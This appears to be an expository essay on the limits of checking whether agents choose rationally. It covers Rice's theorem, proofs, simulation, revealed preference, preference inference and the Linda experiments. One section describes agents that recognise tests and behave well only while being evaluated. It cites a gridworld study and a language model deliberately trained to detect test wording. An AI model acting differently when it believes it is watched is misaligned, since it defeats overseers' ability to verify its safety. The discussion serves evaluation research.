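A checker can also read an agent's program, which might reveal mistakes that no test would find. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what this can achieve. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's outputs for each input, not on how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it.

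Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the property "chooses rationally on every problem" under the success standard if the problems include Skalse's boxes. No computable agent then has this property, so a checker that answers "no" every time is always right. The theorem can apply only if the class of problems is narrow enough for some agent to succeed.

Suppose every problem is a choice between two different amounts of money, and the rational choice is the larger. For any program A, we can write an agent that runs A first and takes the larger amount once A finishes. This agent chooses rationally on every problem if A finishes, and never chooses if A runs forever. If a program could always correctly determine whether an agent is rational on every problem, we could therefore use it to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no program can do.

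Requiring a prompt answer doesn't solve this if there are infinitely many problems. If the problems are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, another agent could run A for n steps on problem n, then take the smaller amount if A has finished and the larger if it hasn't. This agent always answers, but it chooses rationally on every problem only if A never finishes. If there are finitely many problems and a fixed deadline for each answer, a checker can run the agent on all of them, given enough time.

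Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular agent is impossible to check. The program "take the larger amount" obviously chooses rationally on all of these infinitely many problems. Every checker fails on some agent, but for any given agent, either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right.

An answer about whether an agent is rational can be right, though, without anyone having a reason to believe it. For example, an agent might take the smaller amount on problem n only if n is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers. Because the conjecture is still unproved, nobody can say whether this agent is rational on every problem, however simple its program looks.

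### Building an agent together with a proof

A designer can avoid such agents by building only ones that come with a proof. The checker then only has to check each step of the proof, rather than judge every possible program. It accepts the agent if the proof is sound and otherwise returns "don't know". The designer can help by restricting how the program is written, for example by allowing only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, so that the program is certain to finish. However, this method excludes many agents that would have worked well.

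A proof can cover infinitely many problems, which no set of tests can do. But Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses. First, the proof may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, the proof alone can't justify confidence that the agent fails less than once in a billion uses. Second, the proof is about a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings, so the real agent can still fail if the description leaves something out. They expected better techniques to reduce the first weakness, but thought the second would remain.

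In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the small central part of an operating system, does what its specification requires. A 1993 judgment that there were no practical problems for which proofs gave nearly complete assurance now looks too pessimistic. The seL4 proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and on the specification being right. For a rational agent, the specification is the harder part. Someone can prove that a program always takes the option with the highest expected utility, but the proof won't settle whether the program's probabilities are reasonable or whether it should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

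Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) examines whether AI systems with very general abilities stay within limits that people have set. It argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no algorithm can certify this infallibly, completely and quickly for all such systems. This does not rule out certifying particular systems, and the paper accepts that a checker could in principle search through every case in one fixed, finite system.

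The main new argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, will stay the same after the next change. The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after the change, unless the program's behavior has stopped changing.

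The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the modified program runs forever on every input except possibly 0, so it is never safe. Anyone who knows that the original program was safe therefore knows that the modification will make it unsafe. The theorem is still correct because no general method can decide whether the original was safe, but Rice's theorem already establishes that difficulty, and it doesn't come from the change.

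A program can also keep changing and remain certifiably safe. Suppose a modification adds 2 to all of a program's outputs if its output for input 0 is even, and otherwise makes the program run forever. This modification meets the theorem's conditions. Applied repeatedly, it turns a program that always outputs 0 into one that always outputs 2, then 4, and so on. A one-line proof shows that every version finishes. Some rules of self-modification may well make safety impossible to predict, but a designer doesn't have to use them.

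The same preprint shows that if a checker looks only at an agent's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, fixed in advance, someone could write a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This argument assumes that the programmer knows the set. If the tester instead draws 300 problems at random and in secret, they have at least a 95% chance of catching an agent that fails on more than 1% of problems. The argument also doesn't cover a checker that reads the program, although the paper applies its conclusion to every checker that finishes.

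### Testing in a simulated world

Simulation is attractive because it can run much faster than real time and failures in it do no harm. If 1,000 computers each ran a simulated world at 1,000 times normal speed, together they would simulate 342,000 years in about four months.

Simulation takes much more computation when the simulated world contains other agents that also reason. Wang and colleagues had to simulate KataGo while planning moves against it. An exact simulation would have multiplied the computation by roughly the number of positions KataGo searched, which could be 4,096. They mostly used a faster approximation that treated KataGo as if it played its network's first suggestions without searching, and this was good enough for the attack. But shortcuts like this aren't always reliable, and a tester with less computing power than the agent may not be able to finish simulating it. The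 predictor has this problem in "agent simulates predictor".

Accuracy is a more serious limit when the required failure rate is very low. Suppose δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and simulated worlds give to any event. Then, for an agent that behaves the same way in both:

Real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

Simulation can establish a failure rate of one in a billion only if δ is also below one in a billion. Suppose a flight simulator leaves out a kind of sensor fault that occurs once in 10 million hours and always defeats the agent. The agent's real failure rate is then at least 100 times the limit, however many simulated hours it flies without a failure. To confirm from experience that the simulator leaves out no fault this rare, its makers would need about as many hours of real flight as the simulator was meant to replace.

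Simulators are still useful for finding mistakes and for comparing agents with fairly high failure rates. A simulator that is wrong by 0.1% can show that one agent fails on about 2% of problems and another on about 10%. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can expose a bad statistical model of reliability by showing that it makes wrong predictions about moderately reliable systems, but can't confirm that a model stays accurate for systems that almost never fail.

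### Agents that recognise a test

A predictor in Newcomb's problem could forecast the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent in a simulation of the problem. An agent that can tell when it is being simulated could take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and leave with $1,001,000. Any agent that behaves differently during a test can mislead a tester in the same way.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), another preprint, presents this as a theorem. If two agents behave identically in every situation that a test can produce but differently elsewhere, the tester cannot tell from any result which agent they have. The proof is correct but takes only one step, because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Such pairs do exist for almost any finite test, whether or not an agent can recognise the test. One example is an agent that goes wrong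 on a single 64-bit number, paired with an agent that never goes wrong.

Recognising a test also lets an agent defeat random sampling. If an agent fails on a tenth of all real problems and can't tell when it is being tested, it will soon fail a test drawn at random from those problems. But an agent that can recognise the test could pass it, however long it was, and still fail on every real problem.

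Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all the test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe route. In real use they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the results were:

| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
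|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent does not need to know that it is being tested, since the guardrails are enough to make it behave differently. The tester could have exposed the difference immediately by removing the guardrails from half of the test layouts, which is a simpler remedy than the theorem might suggest. The result is a reason to avoid tests that all share an obvious feature that real problems lack.

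To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one to give one label when its instructions contained a particular description of a test and another when they contained a particular description of real use. It chose the intended label every time with the exact wording from training, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when the descriptions were reworded. It gave the label meant for tests 458 times when the wording described a test and 501 times when it described real use, so it hadn't learned to recognise tests in general. The experiment proves that such a model can exist, but because the training deliberately produced the behaviour, it is no evidence of how often models develop it by themselves. On recognition alone, Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best language model they studied, shown one record of a test and one of real use, would rate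 the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

The most useful result in Santos-Grueiro's preprint is a limit on how differently an agent can behave. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If tests and real use are equally likely, then the probability of any action, including a failure, can differ between the two by at most:

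√(2I)

Suppose a fifth of real problems carry an unmistakable sign that they are real, and the rest look exactly like tests. An agent could then pass every test and fail on that fifth, a difference of 20 percentage points. With I at about 0.075, the formula gives a limit of about 39 points, which is valid but loose. If the observations contain no information about testing, the limit is zero and the agent must behave the same way in tests and on real problems.

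A tester can reach zero by letting the agent work on real problems and afterwards checking a random sample of its choices. The agent then cannot tell from anything it sees which choices the tester will check. The 3/n bound holds again as long as the agent and its problems stay the same, but any failure the tester finds has already had real consequences.

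## Judging rationality from behaviour when the goals are unknown

A tester who secretly samples an agent's real choices still has to decide which were mistakes. Suppose Ann leaves her umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain. This is a mistake if she hates getting wet and has read the forecast, but not if she likes walking in the rain, has good reason to distrust the forecaster, or thinks she has lost the umbrella. Her behaviour is the same in every case, so the tester must either assume what she wants and believes or infer it from her other choices.

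### Afriat's theorem

Economists who study revealed preference infer what people want from what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they conclude that she likes the first at least as much. Let p_t be the prices in week t and x_t the basket she buys, so that p_t·x_t is what she spends. Her basket is directly revealed preferred to the basket x_s from another week if:

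p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t

A basket can also be revealed preferred through a chain, if it beats a second basket that beats a third. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that whenever x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, directly or through a chain:

p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s

A shopper who breaks this rule could have bought something she likes at least as much for less money in week s and spent the rest on more goods.

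Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if and only if it fits some utility function on which more is always better. The record fits a utility function if each week's basket has the highest utility of all the baskets the shopper could afford. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) compares Afriat's theorem to de Finetti's, which plays the same role for coherent probabilities.

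Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2 in week 1, and the prices are swapped in week 2. Ann and Beth each spend $10 a week.

| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 6 apples, 2 loaves | 2 apples, 6 loaves | $14 | $14 |
| Ann | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 | $8 |

Beth passes, because in each week the other basket was too expensive. One utility function that fits her record is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b is the number of loaves. In week 1, a basket costs a + 2b dollars, so no basket she can afford has a utility above 10, and hers has exactly 10. The same is true in week 2.

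Ann fails. In week 1 she could have bought her week 2 basket and had $2 left over, so she must like the week 1 basket more. By the same reasoning, her week 2 purchase shows that she likes the week 2 basket more.

Afriat's proof also turns the search for a utility function into simple inequalities. The tester looks for a utility U_t for each week's basket and a positive number λ_t, the value of an extra dollar that week, such that for every pair of weeks:

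U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

For Beth, both utilities can be 0 and both values of λ can be 1, since 0 is less than 4. For Ann, U₂ would have to be at most U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ at most U₂ − 2λ₂, so each utility would have to be smaller than the other, which is impossible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that checking N purchases for GARP takes on the order of N³ steps, which is about a billion for a thousand purchases.

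Passing the test reveals little about what the shopper wants. Beth's record doesn't even show which of her two baskets she prefers, because she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. The theorem also assumes that more is better. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) points out that GARP follows from utility maximisation only under an assumption of this kind. Without it, any record fits a shopper who doesn't care what she buys.

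Ann's failure doesn't prove that she is irrational either. She might have had guests one week who wanted bread, or misread a price. Economists distinguish small failures from large ones by counting a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Ann's contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8, since her other basket cost $8 out of $10. She behaved roughly like someone who wastes up to 20% of her money. The tester has to decide how much waste is compatible with being rational.

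### Tests that almost anyone would pass

Some budgets make it nearly impossible to fail a consistency test. If prices stay the same but a shopper spends $10 in week 1 and $20 in week 2, her choices can't contradict each other, because she couldn't have afforded her week 2 basket in week 1.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power by how often it would fail someone who chose at random among the purchases that use up the budget. With the prices above, such a person fails only if she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples in week 1 and fewer than 3⅓ loaves in week 2. Each has a probability of ⅓, so she fails with probability 1/9 and passes 89% of the time. Beth's passing is therefore very weak evidence that she is rational. If Beth shopped ten times at each set of prices, passing would be much stronger evidence, because a random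 chooser would fail about 97% of the time.

Passing the test might still mean little for a particular shopper. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, object that Bronars's measure ignores what people actually choose. Suppose someone always spends at least half her money on whichever good is cheaper and otherwise chooses at random. She buys at least five apples in week 1 and at least five loaves in week 2, so she cannot fail, even in the version with 97% power.

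Cherchye and Demuynck (2025) use a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that a consumer behaves randomly. They reject it only if the data provide enough evidence that she is at least approximately maximising a utility function. This seems better than presuming rationality until the data contradict it, since a shopper whose budget lines never cross no longer passes by default.

### One policy, opposite goals

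Afriat's test assumes that the shopper is trying to get what she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p contains all the agent's skills and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

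Any reward function can fit any policy, because the planner might ignore rewards and always produce π. It is also possible to reverse both parts at once. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose Beth always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. All of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
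|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Beth is perfectly rational in the first row, always wrong in the second, and indifferent in the third. Watching her for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, since what she says is part of her behaviour, and someone who always acts against her goals might also misreport them.

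This matters to anyone who wants to help her. If a drink's reward could be anything from −1 to 1, a waiter who brings her tea might leave her 2 worse off than coffee would have, and bringing coffee carries the same risk. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible one.

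### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a planner that always picks the worst option, however strange it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff's prior usually does. Any explanation that fits π can be used to produce π, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. Each of the three explanations in the table is little more than a copy of π with a few extra instructions, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

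A description of someone's real goals and biases probably has to include more information than a description of their behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how much of each price was due to bias. Two observers could agree about everything a person does and still disagree about how much is bias, since judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture.

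Even if the observer finds the right explanation, its opposite is about equally simple, because it takes only a few instructions to reverse both the reward and whether the agent seeks or avoids it. A small difference in length can still matter. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. But there's no guarantee that the shorter explanation is the right one, because a program that finds the lowest reward is as short as one that finds the highest.

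The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, though they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann make the modest requirement that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. But as with AIXI's priors, there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

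### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often. If V(a) is the value of option a, then for some positive β:

P(a) is proportional to e^(β × V(a))

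Suppose Beth takes tea 95% of the time and β is 1. Tea is then worth about 2.9 more to her than coffee, since ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9. If β were −1, the same choices would mean that coffee is worth about 2.9 more. The data give the size of the difference, but we have to assume that β is positive to conclude that she prefers tea.

This assumption fails for people who make the same mistake repeatedly. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 95% of days, the formula implies that he strongly prefers smoking. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with some of these cases by inferring a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission as a promising first attempt at a more flexible method. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

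We could also learn about the planner from tasks where the rewards are known. If Beth can press one of two buttons, and only the left one pays $10, her pressing it suggests that she doesn't always choose the worst option. But this works only if she wants the money and chooses drinks the way she chooses buttons.

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions. Dennett held that describing someone as having beliefs and desires presupposes that they are fully rational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, replies that it presupposes only that they are similar to us, which is why we can easily imagine someone making a mistake we might make. Stich's view seems closer to how people interpret one another. It could rule out the interpretation that Beth always defeats her own purposes, but it is less helpful for an agent that isn't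 much like us.

Evolution also doesn't ensure that an agent's beliefs are usually true. Stich describes experiments by John Garcia and colleagues in which rats ate food with a distinctive taste and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After one such experience, they avoided that taste. Suppose that in the wild only 5% of the foods a rat learns to avoid are harmful, that avoiding a harmless food does the rat 1 unit of harm, and that eating a harmful one does it 100. If the rat's aversion is a belief that the food is harmful, the belief is false 95% of the time. But avoiding the food does 0.95 units of harm on average, while eating it does 5. Whether the rat is making a mistake depends on whether we judge it by truth or survival.

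### The Linda problem

Probability theory may seem to provide a test that doesn't depend on goals. Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either is to be true alone. In the best-known experiment on this rule, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 121 of the students (85%) chose it.

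Some of them might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried several other versions:

| Version | Participants | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate, with the first statement adding "whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
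| Rate from 1 to 9, graduate students who had taken statistics | 64 | 36% |

People made the same mistake in a game that didn't mention probability. Players picked a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the first. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence. This is stronger evidence than the answers to the original question, because nearly everyone would rather win $25, and the choice doesn't depend on how they understand the word "probable".

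Wording still made a large difference. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. When the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this mistake. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Tversky and Kahneman called a wrong answer a fallacy only when most people who gave it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake in reasoning and should have known better. After 62 doctors had judged the likelihood of symptoms, Tversky and Kahneman asked them how they had understood the question. Sixty had understood it as intended, although doctors broke the rule in 91% of cases on average. This makes a general misunderstanding unlikely. The experiments can't show how often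 people make the mistake in ordinary life, however, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it.

### Mistakes and underlying ability

Some psychologists and philosophers concluded that ordinary people lack the ability to reason properly about many subjects. *Reason and Rationality* calls this the pessimistic interpretation. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could support it.

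Cohen distinguished competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on attention, memory and other limits. Fluent speakers make slips of grammar, but these don't show that they don't know their own language. His argument has three steps:

- The only evidence for a rule of good reasoning is people's intuitions about particular cases. A theory of how people ought to reason is the simplest set of rules that fits most of them.
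- A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning uses the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way.
- The two theories must therefore be identical, so people's competence can't fall short of the correct rules.

On this view, any experiment that seemed to find a faulty competence would only show that the rules needed revising. Cohen accepted that people often reason badly, but attributed this to performance.

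It is unclear what Cohen's view implies about the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments, one based on all feminist bank tellers being bank tellers and the other on how much Linda resembles a feminist. Only 35% found the first more convincing. If those reactions count as intuitions, they seem to be evidence against the conjunction rule. Cohen could reply that most people accept the rule in general terms, and that a simple theory may ignore some intuitions. But he would then need to justify ignoring these intuitions without assuming the rule is correct.

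Stich's main objection is that people may differ in their reasoning competence, as they differ in language, so Cohen's method would produce different rules for different people. If each person's own rules are correct for them, someone with foolish rules reasons perfectly whenever he follows them. If the majority's rules are the standard for everyone, there may be no majority, or the majority may be wrong. Most people, for example, seem to overlook regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good exam result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Stich also thinks it is hard to dismiss all errors as slips. In Wason's selection task, some people kept defending their choice of cards after seeing a card that proved it wrong.

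Stich prefers to compare people's reasoning with the rules that experts accept after careful reflection. This standard explains why someone who finds regression to the mean counterintuitive will usually defer to statisticians. It is sensible for the conjunction rule, which experts don't dispute, but much less useful for Newcomb's problem, on which they disagree.

Stein's *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) examines Cohen's general argument and the version in which people reach the correct rules by adjusting their principles and intuitions until the two agree. It concludes that neither establishes that humans are rational. His book *Without Good Reason* argues that the question needs an empirical answer. In a review of the book, the philosopher J. D. Kenyon worries that Stein may be too ready to see systematic errors as innate irrationality, when people may only be prone to errors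 in particular circumstances.

Stich and Stein seem right that Cohen can't settle the matter without experiments. But his argument shows that an experiment can't supply its own standard of good reasoning. Someone has to justify the conjunction rule separately before we can conclude that the 85% of students who violated it in the Linda problem were wrong.

### What a test must fix in advance

Suppose a man pays $5 for a coffee when the café next door sells the same coffee for $3. To decide whether he chose badly, a tester must specify four things:

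- **Goals:** He may prefer to support the more expensive café. A tester can offer a prize that nearly everyone wants, as in the dice game, but must still assume that the prize matters more to the person than anything else at stake.
- **Information:** He may not know the other café's price. Telling him may not be enough, because people don't always believe what testers tell them. In a 1975 experiment that Stich describes, participants learned that the scores they had received on a task were fake, yet those who had received high scores continued to rate their own ability more highly.
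- **Options:** He may think the cheaper café is closed, or not have noticed it. A tester who counts only the options he had in mind can't fault him for choosing the best of them, but could still ask whether he should have looked for others.
- **The norm:** If comparing prices would take him ten minutes, stopping at the first café might be the best policy even if it isn't the cheapest choice. The tester has to decide whether to judge the purchase, the policy that led to it, or only whether his choices are consistent with one another.

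If the tester makes these decisions after seeing the results, they can reach almost any verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann construct a reward function that assigns 1 to each action the agent takes and 0 to every other action, which makes the agent's choices flawless. Reversing the signs makes every one of those choices the worst available.
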